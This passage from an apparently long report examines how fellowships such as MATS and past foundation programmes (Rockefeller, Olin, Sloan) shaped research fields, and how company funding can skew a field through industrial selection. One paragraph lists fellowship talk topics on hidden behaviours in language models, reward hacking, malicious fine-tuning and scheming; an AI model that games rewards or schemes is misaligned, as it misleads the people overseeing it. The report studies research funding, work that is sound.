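| Early 2026 | 87 | Over 50 | Up to 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

More mentors could widen the range of topics, but not if the new mentors work on the same things as the existing ones. Some mentors also have more influence than others. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows so far, as many as some whole cohorts.

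### Interpretability's share of the cohort

In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of MATS fellows' presentations featured interpretability. MATS had about 60 fellows at the time, in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers. If the presentations reflect what the fellows worked on, about 33 of them were studying interpretability, or between 6 and 7 per cent of the field's researchers. MATS recognised that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field, and its organisers decided to make interpretability less dominant in later cohorts.

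The mix was quite different one cohort earlier. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that evaluations and demonstrations made up a third of final projects and mechanistic interpretability a fifth. The two counts are not fully comparable, because the summer one covers projects and a narrower kind of interpretability. Still, a change in newcomers' interests is unlikely to be the only cause of such a large shift within months. Sixteen of the 23 mentors listed for the winter programme were new, and that change is at least as good an explanation.

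MATS does not appear to have published a comparable percentage for any later cohort, but its other published material suggests more work on control and on detecting misbehaviour. The titles of selected talks from its early 2026 cohort included hidden behaviours in language models, ways to uncover misaligned models, safeguards against malicious fine-tuning and preventing reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to reward). In autumn 2026, several streams focus on control, monitoring or scheming. However, organisers choose such talks to interest an audience, and a list of streams does not show how many fellows are in each, so interpretability's present share could be well below half or still close to it.

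A mentor's specialty has also become less informative about what fellows study. Nanda now takes what MATS calls a pragmatic approach, which can mean studying a model's internals or reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A few years ago, many researchers would have called the latter an evaluation. Counting fellows by their mentor's specialty would therefore overstate how many study model internals.

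It would take fairly little work to find out whether the organisers kept their resolution. MATS (2025) put the posters and talks from its summer cohort of 98 fellows online, and did the same for the next cohort. Two people could classify each project by its method and question, without seeing the mentor's name, and check how often they agreed. They could then repeat this for each new cohort.

### What mentors pass on

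Evidence from other sciences suggests that mentors' topics spread through their students. In biomedical research, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* reports that scientists whose publications resembled those of their graduate mentor went on to train more people. A research approach whose students stay close to their mentors' work could therefore grow faster than one whose students move to other topics. But the link does not show that staying close helps, because scientists in a growing area may both stay close to their mentors' work and have more students to teach.

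The same research suggests that trainees were more likely to become independent researchers if they combined the different topics their graduate and postdoctoral mentors had worked on. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that having several doctoral supervisors was an advantage. Having supervisors from different specialties was riskier, because it raised the chances both of having many students later and of having none.

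A fellowship could reduce its influence on topics, for instance by giving an interpretability fellow a second mentor who works on theory. Ten weeks may be too short to combine two approaches, and some fellows would finish with nothing to show an employer. The extension phase seems a better time to try it, because fellows have usually completed a first project by then and a failure would harm them less.

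### Where the alumni go

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent described their current work as alignment research (49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent independently). Only 1.4 per cent said they worked on making AI more capable. About 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum.

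Only 46 per cent of the alumni replied, so the true share who worked on alignment could be anywhere from about 36 per cent (0.46 × 78), if none of the others did, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did. People who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so the true share is more likely to be below 78 per cent than above it.

Several alumni credited MATS with helping to create new organisations. One wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would not exist without the programme. A founder of Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, thought MATS had sped up the organisation's research agenda by more than a year. An organisation can pursue an approach for much longer than a fellowship lasts, so a few new organisations might affect the field more than dozens of first papers.

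Contacts seem to matter at least as much as skills. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a later survey, finds that alumni more often said MATS had helped them through professional connections and a stronger CV than through new skills. Engaged alumni were more likely to respond to that survey too. If fellows find work through contacts, their next job will tend to be with people their mentor knows, which gives the mentor's approach another advantage.

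Among 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programmes in alignment, AI governance and related areas, 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. About 12 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand and 11 per cent had done one afterwards. MATS tended to come later in the sequence, with 15.1 per cent of its fellows having done another fellowship before it and 6.9 per cent doing one after. At ERA, a British programme, 9.5 per cent had done one before and 20.2 per cent did one after.

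MATS shared the most participants with other technical programmes. Thirteen people had attended both MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentorship scheme, and nine had attended both MATS and AI Safety Camp. These counts come from people's profiles, which may be incomplete, and current fellows have not yet had time to attend another programme. The counts also do not show what anyone studied, so a second fellowship could have introduced someone to a new approach or given them more time with the same one while they looked for a job.

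### The missing comparison

These figures do not show what MATS changed, because nobody has published what happened to similar applicants whom it rejected. In the 2024 alumni survey, nearly four in five respondents who had published thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme, but people are poor at judging what they would have done otherwise. The programme admitted only 15 per cent of its applicants in winter 2023–24, and many of the rest may have found another way into the field.

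Studies of medical training programmes have made this comparison. Bredella, McGroarty and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, collected data on the promotions, grants and publications of successful and unsuccessful applicants to a two-year award at Harvard. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* follows applicants for an NIH fellowship as well as recipients.

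MATS is now well placed to do this. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and *MATS fellow selection* describes its first centralised review of applications, which used language models for scoring in the early stages. Those scores would let researchers compare fellows with rejected applicants who had looked equally strong on paper. The mentors' later interviews would remain a problem, just as the NIH's interviews were. Azoulay and colleagues recommend that programmes with more applicants than places build an evaluation into their design. The simplest version would be a lottery among candidates a mentor cannot choose between.

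Both groups would need to report their research topics when they applied and again two or three years later. Rejected applicants who joined another fellowship should stay in the comparison, since people turned away from MATS often do this. The result would show what MATS adds beyond its applicants' other options, which is what a funder choosing between programmes needs to know.

A separate test could isolate the influence of mentors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with 12 mentors and offers from five. That many offers was unusual, but a fellow needs only two to have a choice. If fellows with no strong preference between two mentors agreed to be assigned to one at random, MATS could check how many were still working on their mentor's approach two years later.

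## What happened when foundations built new fields

Fellows need somewhere to work after their fellowships end, so foundations that set out to build new fields have also paid for research centres, instruments, conferences and professors' work, sometimes for decades. The histories of these fields cover far more time than any study of alignment funding could, but they are hard to learn from because each field developed only once and nobody knows what would have happened without the money.

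### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies spent heavily on science but let universities choose what to study. Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* that the trustees were afraid of seeming to dictate the course of research, so they mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments. Almost all of the $45 million that the philanthropies spent on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933 went to such purposes.

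American universities soon outgrew this kind of support. To stay influential, the Rockefeller Foundation had to concentrate on fewer subjects. A reorganisation in 1928 gave its officers more power to choose them, so the foundation's priorities depended heavily on who those officers were. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who ran the natural sciences division for about a year, wanted to support research on photosynthesis and the basic science behind farming and forestry. He resigned in 1931, and the foundation replaced him with Warren Weaver, a physicist from the University of Wisconsin who thought the long-term future of the physical sciences lay in biology.

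Weaver's first plan, from 1932, also covered earth science, psychology and statistics. The foundation's president removed most of these, and the trustees ended the earth science grants in 1934, after the Depression cut the foundation's income. Kohler thinks the shortage of money helped Weaver by getting rid of subjects that would have distracted him.

Weaver came to rely on project grants. A typical one paid about $6,700 a year for three years (roughly $160,000 a year in today's money) and usually supported applying a physical technique to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in endocrinology and nutrition, and 6 in genetics. Niels Bohr and two colleagues received money to use radioactive isotopes in physiology, and Theodor Svedberg to develop the ultracentrifuge, which spins solutions fast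 enough to separate proteins and other large molecules.

These grants gave Weaver much more control than the foundation had wanted in the 1920s, and the Rockefeller Archive Center describes the programme as top-down science. Weaver picked projects that fitted his plan and could often influence their content discreetly. In biochemistry he mostly backed chemists, physicists and physiologists, and passed over the discipline's older American leaders. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the Rockefeller programme, knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

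Weaver preferred fields that had already shown some success and could produce more with a moderate amount of money. He left most nutrition research to government agencies and drug companies, which were already paying for it, and supported only the biochemistry of vitamins. He also did little to build biophysics, although it was close to his own interests. Young physicists were reluctant to enter a field with so few permanent jobs, and the foundation was unwilling in 1938 to pay for the professorships and laboratories that would have attracted them.

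The programme ran until 1951. By then industry and public funders were pursuing the same techniques, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, and the foundation moved its natural science money to agriculture.

### Did Weaver create the field?

Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938, 15 years before the discovery of the structure of DNA. *A report on scientific branch creation*, an admirer's recommendation of an essay on the programme, credits him and the foundation with "basically" creating the field through very early funding. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Warren Weaver* (2024) more cautiously credits him with a profound influence on biology worldwide.

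According to Kohler, the idea behind the programme was not new. Geneticists, embryologists and hormone researchers were already promoting chemical and physical methods in the 1920s and early 1930s. Weaver added money and an outsider's indifference to the boundaries between disciplines. In 1936 he admitted that a considerable part of his grants had produced more research "without changing, in any significant way, the nature or quality" of it. But he thought that other work, such as Linus Pauling's research, would not have happened without the programme. Weaver had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though he also knew best what his grantees had been planning.

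The programme drew complaints from the start that it steered research. Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, reviewed it in 1934. He warned that its grants would tempt scientists into the chosen areas, and thought that some projects had been funded more because they fitted the foundation's scheme than because they were likely to work. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who had commissioned the review, accepted part of this. If a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, he wrote, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal for the prosecution of these studies". He kept the programme anyway and told the officers to be careful.

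According to García Deister (2011), the historian Pnina Abir-Am later judged the programme more harshly, as a "colonisation" of biology by physics meant to produce quick scientific progress. García Deister adds that the foundation could have been one of the steadiest funders between 1930 and 1960 without being important to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. Other historians have disputed Abir-Am's account, and *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes a widespread view that foundations, and Weaver in particular, played a vital part in laying the groundwork for molecular biology.

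Lily Kay raises a different objection in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993). She argues that the foundation had a large influence, and she sees a problem in a private body having so much. *Lily E Kay & Rockefeller Foundation* (2023) summarises the book as a study of how private centres of power shape the scientific agenda, with the foundation and its grantee Caltech as the main examples. Kay also argues that the Americans who designed molecular biology in those decades laid the intellectual and social groundwork for genetic engineering.

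There is good evidence that the programme changed how some scientists worked. The programme paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States and supported George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes control chemical reactions, which later won them a Nobel Prize. The evidence that Weaver created molecular biology is much weaker, because many scientists already wanted to do this kind of research and might have found the money elsewhere. The field probably developed sooner because of him, but nobody can say how many years sooner, or what Spoehr's programme would have produced with the same money.

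### The Olin Foundation and law and economics

Law and economics applies economic reasoning to legal rules. For example, a scholar might judge whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the losses it would probably have prevented. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, long before the John M. Olin Foundation became its main patron. An earlier funder, the Volker Fund, helped bring Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to Chicago.

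*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) summarises the best-known history of what followed, by the political scientist Steven Teles. The central figure was Henry Manne, a law professor with a talent for fundraising that he developed by trial and error, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014). In 1971 he started a summer school that taught economics to law professors. He later set up a research centre, conferences, a course for federal judges, and fellowships that helped economists take a law degree.

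The Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and then spread it to the most prestigious law schools. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* reports that the foundation spent more than $68 million on the field between 1977 and 2002, funding scholars, graduate students, books, conferences and new centres. About $50 million of its support went to work within law schools, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. This was fairly cheap at first. Teles could trace $4.45 million in contributions from Olin and other conservative foundations for 1985 to 1989.

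Law and economics grew in unusually favourable conditions. Douglas Baird, a Chicago professor, recalled that a major law review accepted articles of his four days after he had the idea for them, because so few people had applied economics to the subject before. Gindis and Medema, in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, argue that Manne would have failed if law schools had not already wanted more social science. It also helped Manne that the rival law and society movement, which tried to bring sociology into legal research, never became well established in law schools. The gap between the two movements existed before Olin's money, which may have widened it.

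The evidence on fellowships is thinner than their reputation suggests. Of the 33 people who held Manne's fellowships for economists, 16 found academic jobs, mostly in law schools. This is a high rate, but economists willing to take a second degree may well have been heading for universities anyway. A later Olin programme gave conservatives and moderates one or two years of funding to prepare for careers as law professors. Teles, quoted in *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (Cady, 2010), thought it was too early to tell whether that programme had worked, and very hard to separate its effect from a change in law schools' willingness to hire conservatives.

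Olin also lost some control over the field as it grew. *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics* recounts Teles's observation that moderate liberals came to dominate law and economics, rather than the free-market scholars the foundation preferred. Manne took a different approach as dean of George Mason University's law school. Farrell and Kimberly (2009) contrast his explicitly libertarian school with Olin's programmes at a wide range of law schools, some of them not at all conservative. Olin's strategy reached more of the profession, but the law schools chose their own professors, who decided what questions to study.

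### What two weeks of economics did to judges

Manne's course for federal judges is the only part of this history whose effects have been measured well. The two-week course ran from 1976 to 1998, with a stay at a beachside hotel paid for judges and their families. Milton Friedman lectured, but so did more liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson. Corporations and conservative foundations provided much of the money. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

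Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared judges' decisions before and after the course. Judges who never attended differed from those who did, so the main analysis leaves them out and compares attendees with colleagues who took the course in other years. In simplified form, the model is

outcome = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + γ × attended + error,

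where "attended" is 0 before the course and 1 afterwards, and γ is the effect of the course. The timing of attendance was partly a matter of luck. The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s the course was usually full, so late applicants had to wait for another session. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should not have had different kinds of cases from their colleagues.

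| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal judges' opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by about 16 percentage points |
| Prison sentences for convicted defendants | Up by about 6 points |
| The same, for crimes other than drug crimes | Up by about 8 points |
| The same, for drug crimes | Up by about 4 points, not clearly different from zero |

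The results for prison sentences are striking because the course covered little criminal law. Judges seem to have applied the general idea that harsher penalties deter crime. Friedman argued for legalising drugs in his lectures, which may explain the weaker effect on drug sentences. The judges picked up economic concepts but not statistical methods, and their opinions used no more quantitative language than before.

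The finding on votes against agencies is less certain than it appears in the table. In most versions of the analysis, attendees' votes had already shifted relative to their colleagues' in the three years before the course, which could mean that some judges signed up because their views were changing. The results for language and agency votes also disappear when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years. The sentencing result holds under that weighting, though Ash and colleagues could not rule out an earlier trend there either. Because nearly everyone in the comparison eventually took the course, the study provides little evidence about effects beyond about six years.

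Ash and colleagues also roughly estimate the course's effect on the whole judiciary. By their most cautious figure, attending made a judge 5 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote in an economic case. Multiplying this by the 40 per cent of judges who attended gives 2 points, or about a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and early 2000s. Even half that effect would be large for a two-week course.

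Afterwards, Manne's centre sent judges reading material, invited them to further events and offered advanced courses, which may explain part of the effect. Unlike most fellows, the judges had jobs for life in which they could immediately use what they had learned.

### The Sloan Foundation and cognitive science

Cognitive science, which combines psychology, computer science, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience to study the mind, was also under way before its main foundation began funding it. According to *Cognitive science*, many historians date the field to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Over the next twenty years or so, it acquired research centres, conferences, journals and what the same account calls a "substantial infusion of funds" from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

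In 1978 a committee reported to Sloan's advisers on the state of the art. It presented the six disciplines as one field that aimed to find out how minds represent and process information. Researchers in those disciplines objected because the report seemed to settle questions they were still arguing about, including whether such a field existed. A funder has to describe a new field to support it, and the description tends to favour whichever approach its advisers already share. In this case, they shared a view of the mind as something like a computer.

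Cognitive science survived the end of Sloan's programme, but not in the form the report had described. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* finds that the mix of disciplines kept changing, though the hope of uniting them remained. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* reports that a 1991 planning workshop at the US National Science Foundation still gave the highest priority to programmes that would produce more interdisciplinary cognitive scientists. Participants in a 1993 follow-up meeting wanted new courses on artificial neural networks, the neuroscience of cognition and how thinking depends on its surroundings. Other foundations had also turned to funding brain research. The Los Angeles Times article *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* describes a $12 million programme in which the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts paid for centres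 at several universities and institutes.

Law and economics probably had an easier task than cognitive science, because it needed only law schools to hire people who knew some economics, and many wanted to. A cognitive scientist usually had to get a job in a psychology, linguistics or computer science department, where colleagues judged the work by their own discipline's standards. Sloan could pay for meetings between disciplines, but departments still decided whom to hire.

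### Failures, and the trouble with success stories

Histories of philanthropy are mostly about fields that grew. Muehlhauser wrote his case studies for Open Philanthropy when it was deciding how to build up the field of AI risk research. He chose cases that had good sources and resembled the field as it was in 2016. His starting points included a list that accompanied Karnofsky's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012) and a published collection of philanthropic achievements. One of his main conclusions is that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and calls for proposals, often work.

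Fellowships may help new fields succeed, but studying only successful fields is a poor way to find out. Suppose that foundations tried to build 100 fields and paid for fellowships in 80 of them. If eight of those 80 flourished, and two of the other 20 did, the success rate was 10 per cent with or without fellowships. But anyone who studied only the ten successes would find fellowships in 80 per cent of them and might conclude that fellowships were the main reason they succeeded.

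Muehlhauser included two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology aimed to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Donors kept both fields going for decades. Their advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and dismissed the scientists in neighbouring fields, who pushed back. By one cryonicist's account, researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue kept cryonicists out of their professional society and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

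Muehlhauser is unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Two failures are too few to show which methods work, but they suggest that money cannot easily make up for hostility from the scientists a new field needs to recruit. Alignment research has less of this problem now because its researchers use the same models and methods as the rest of machine learning.

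A comparison within the conservative legal movement is more informative. While law and economics was growing, conservative donors also paid for law firms meant to bring cases in the public interest. Each firm covered a region, depended on local businessmen and mostly reacted to cases that liberals had started, and the firms achieved little. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a blunt report on their failings for the Scaife Foundation, and many donors then changed their approach. A second generation of firms specialised by issue instead of region and won important Supreme Court cases. The donors and the cause were much the same in both periods, so the change in design is a plausible reason for the improvement, although the courts had also become more conservative.

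The amount of money funders spend explains less about a field's growth than one might expect. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders in the late 1960s and 1970s played a large part in the rise of bioethics, which took over medical ethics from doctors who had neglected it. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million to build up geriatric medicine in the United States. The grants clearly sped up the specialty's growth, but some had disappointing results, and Muehlhauser finds their value for money hard to judge. American environmentalism grew quickly with many small donors and no dominant foundation.

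He also doubts that other movements could copy the free-market economists who gained so much influence from the 1970s. Their ideas promised to benefit large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. The same caution applies to law and economics. Manne asked 11 large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing what economics might do for competition law, and ten paid within weeks.

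### When the main funder leaves

When a foundation leaves a field, the damage depends on who can take over the funding. Rockefeller stopped funding molecular biology when public and commercial money was plentiful. Olin had always planned to close, and it gave its law schools large final grants. Harvard Law School received $10 million after 18 years of support, at the time the largest foundation grant in the school's history (Harvard Law School, 2003). Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* announced a smaller grant and noted that the programme's graduates were already teaching at law schools including Columbia, Harvard and the London School of Economics. Schools that hire these graduates have to keep paying them even if foundation funding ends.

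Nuclear security was more vulnerable to losing a major funder. The MacArthur Foundation had been one of the largest private funders of research and advocacy on nuclear weapons for decades, but it decided to leave the field and wound down its programme by 2023. No foundation of similar size was ready to replace it. Government money was a poor substitute for many grantees because their work involved criticising government policy. The risk from nuclear weapons had not fallen, so the need for the work did not predict whether its funding would last.

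Alignment research depends at least as heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Its *History of Philanthropy* lists a case study of philanthropy and nuclear weapons among the work it commissioned. A promise of several years' notice and a final grant, as Olin gave its law schools, would reduce the danger for organisations that depend on Coefficient, but it would not help researchers whose approach has no other source of jobs.

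### What lasted, and who employs the researchers

| Instrument | Example | What lasted | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants and new equipment | Rockefeller | Biochemists who could use physical methods | Other funders might have paid later |
| Centres in existing institutions | Olin | Law school programmes and their graduates | Law schools already wanted social science |
| Short courses for people already in post | Manne's course for judges | Changed rulings for some years | Some judges may have been changing anyway |
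| Fellowships | Manne's fellowships for economists | 16 of 33 fellows in academic jobs | Nobody followed similar people without fellowships |
| Support for work across disciplines | Sloan | A shared name, journals and meetings | The disciplines never fully merged |

The longest-lasting results came from funding that put people or equipment into institutions with money of their own. Universities employed Weaver's biochemists and Olin's law professors, and the federal government employed the judges. Centres and equipment also remained after particular donors lost enthusiasm. However, the funder could not control what people did later, as Olin discovered.

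Alignment differs from all of these fields in that AI companies are both funders and major employers. The corporations that funded Manne hoped to benefit from his ideas, but they did not employ the professors who developed those ideas or decide which papers those professors could publish. An AI company can pay for a newcomer's training, offer them a job and control access to the models they want to study.

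This makes alignment research as a whole less vulnerable than nuclear security was. If Coefficient left, many researchers could move to companies and keep working on the safety of AI models. They would work mainly on questions that matter to their employers, so interpretability and evaluations of current models would probably fare better than theory or safe-by-design systems that might replace those models. Some approaches could disappear even if the number of people in the field stayed the same, and a funder that counted only researchers would not notice.

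Weaver let drug companies fund the parts of nutrition that they would pay for, and a foundation could likewise leave AI companies to fund the alignment research they need for their own products. The approaches that companies neglect are in much the same position as biophysics in 1938 and would need more than project grants. A foundation that wants them to last will probably have to pay for permanent jobs outside the companies, which Rockefeller refused to do for biophysics.

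## How company money changes what a field studies

A company can influence a field by funding outside researchers whose methods already give results it likes. These researchers then run more experiments, publish more and train more students than their colleagues. The field gradually moves towards their methods, even though every researcher has stayed honest and the company hasn't had to tell anyone what to find.

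Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this process industrial selection. It requires three conditions, all present in alignment research: researchers who disagree about methods, a career system that rewards productive people, and a company that can choose whom to fund.

### Heart-rhythm drugs

Holman and Bruner's main example comes from cardiology. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so in the 1970s some doctors hoped that drugs to suppress irregular beats would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs sometimes made the irregularity worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the treatment by whether those patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether a drug reduced the number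 of irregular beats. Their method took days or weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more.

Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. One speaker there called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". By the mid-1980s the default was the quicker measure, counting extra beats, even among researchers without company money. Medscape describes eliminating extra beats after a heart attack as the treatment paradigm of the 1970s and 1980s. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

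Morganroth held the same views before and after he began working with the companies. Winkle changed his mind when he noticed potentially deadly side effects. He began stricter studies, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Several company-funded researchers later helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, so it is hard to argue that the money had corrupted them.

The quick measure might have spread without the companies, because it also saved researchers time and money. Winkle's cancelled contracts are therefore better evidence of industrial selection than the measure's popularity.

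### How the model works

Holman and Bruner turned this argument into a simulation of 20 researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. The true recovery rate is 50 per cent without treatment and 45 per cent with the drug. In each round, researchers test whichever option they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Their methods differ, so the drug might appear to succeed 52 per cent of the time in one researcher's tests and 41 per cent in another's.

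The company funds a researcher if

drug's success rate with that researcher's method > 0.45 + T,

where T is a threshold that the company sets. In one set of simulations T was 0.03, so the company funded anyone whose method gave the drug a success rate above 48 per cent. Researchers normally run between 50 and 100 tests per round, and company money lets them run F more. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of one of the remaining researchers:

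chance of copying researcher k = k's tests ÷ all the remaining researchers' tests.

Company money therefore produces more results now and more researchers with the same method later.

An invented example with simpler rules shows how these two effects combine. Suppose 100 researchers are testing a slightly harmful drug. Forty use a quick method, and 60 per cent of their trials favour the drug. The other 60 use a slow method, and 40 per cent of their trials favour it. Everyone runs the same number of trials until a company pays the quick group to run twice as many. After each round, 30 per cent of each group retires, and newcomers copy the two methods in proportion to the number of trials each group has run.

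| | Researchers using the quick method | Quick method's share of trials | Trials that favour the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 40 | 40% | 48% |
| Round 1 | 40 | 57% | 51% |
| Round 2 | 45 | 62% | 52% |
| Round 3 | 50 | 67% | 53% |

In the first round, the extra trials turn a narrow majority against the drug into a narrow majority for it. By the end of the third round, after more retirements, 55 of the 100 researchers use the quick method. If the company then stopped paying, about 51 per cent of trials would still favour the drug, because the researchers it had helped to multiply would still be there.

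In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even small amounts of company money made researchers clearly less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger amounts reduced their chances further. The money had no effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had no reason to fund one researcher over another. Varied methods made the field less reliable even without company money, because some of them happened to favour the drug.

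The model includes only the drawbacks of variety, so it is not an argument against funding several approaches to alignment. In it, researchers' methods differ only in how they distort the answer, and no method can reveal something that the others miss. The model best fits disputes about measurement, such as whether a good score on a safety test means that an AI system is safe. It applies less well to the choice between interpretability and theory, although newcomers probably copy productive researchers' topics as well as their methods.

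### Why public money may not correct the bias

Holman and Bruner found that a public funder can increase the company's influence rather than offset it if it rewards productivity. In their model, the public funder supported anyone who ran at least 75 tests per round. A researcher who would normally run 60 falls short, but with company money for another 20 she qualifies for a public grant as well. The bias shrank when the public funder ignored company-funded tests in judging applicants.

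Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real funder could tell which work a company had paid for. They also object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. In their own simulation of 100 scientists, the company has to learn by trial and error. It becomes more likely to fund scientists again if it likes their results, and it makes half of its choices at random to keep learning about the others. When the scientists' methods varied a lot, the company could still often prevent them from agreeing on the truth.

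Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted the bias, though scientists took longer to agree than with the random funder alone and sometimes never did. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore suggest trying partial lotteries. They did not compare the random funder with one that rewards merit, so some of the benefit may come from having a second source of money. The bias would also return if reviewers used publication records to decide who could enter a lottery.

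### Sponsorship in health research

Simulations can show that industrial selection is possible, but not how often it happens. The broadest evidence on research agendas comes from a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, who searched for studies of company sponsorship in any field and found 36. Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors and, according to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, showed that industry tends to prioritise research on things companies can sell. Another seven examined companies' internal documents and described strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

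In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri explains that medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices, while food companies typically fund studies of single nutrients instead of whole diets. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites another of Fabbri's studies, in which 40 per cent of the projects that food companies sponsored concerned lack of exercise and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Judging whether that balance is wrong would require the same percentages for publicly funded projects on the same diseases.

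Research on exercise can be accurate and still mislead people about food. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, explain why by comparing it to sneezing. Someone who starts sneezing has reason to suspect a cold, but less reason if she learns that the pollen count is high, because pollen could explain the sneezing. In the same way, good evidence that inactivity causes obesity can lead a reasonable person to blame sugary drinks less. They describe how Coca-Cola funded and publicised research on exercise, and how tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and air pollution as causes of lung disease. Much of this research was sound, so checking each study for errors would not have shown that it could mislead people.

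The 19 comparisons of topics are fairly consistent, but each covers a single point in time, so they cannot show whether companies changed what scientists studied or chose scientists who were already studying it. Research on universities is less consistent. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some analysts found industry ties had skewed academic agendas, while others found no significant effect. Most of these analysts relied on interviews, surveys or case studies, and researchers may not notice what influences them. Looking only at scientists with direct company ties also misses those like the cardiologists who adopted the quick measure without any company money.

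### Companies in AI research

AI companies have more ways to influence a field than drug companies do, because they are major employers and own the leading models. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced how this came about. In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70 per cent did. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they are best read as background to the present situation.

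Direct funding of papers is a smaller part of companies' role in the field. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4 per cent of papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022, when the data end. The true shares are probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to name their funders and may not count free computing time as funding.

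Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. In Holman and Bruner's model, this kind of prominence attracts newcomers to a method. But company-funded papers may be cited more partly because companies fund people who were already well known, or because they pay for software and datasets that other researchers then have to cite.

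The paper's full title also refers to greater insularity and a stronger preference for recent work, but these differences are small and don't suggest a closed circle of company-funded researchers. Company-funded papers cited one another only about 2 percentage points more than average, and this own-group preference was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. The work that company-funded papers cited was on average about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited. Company-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77 per cent of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, against 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for unfunded ones.

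### What company researchers leave out

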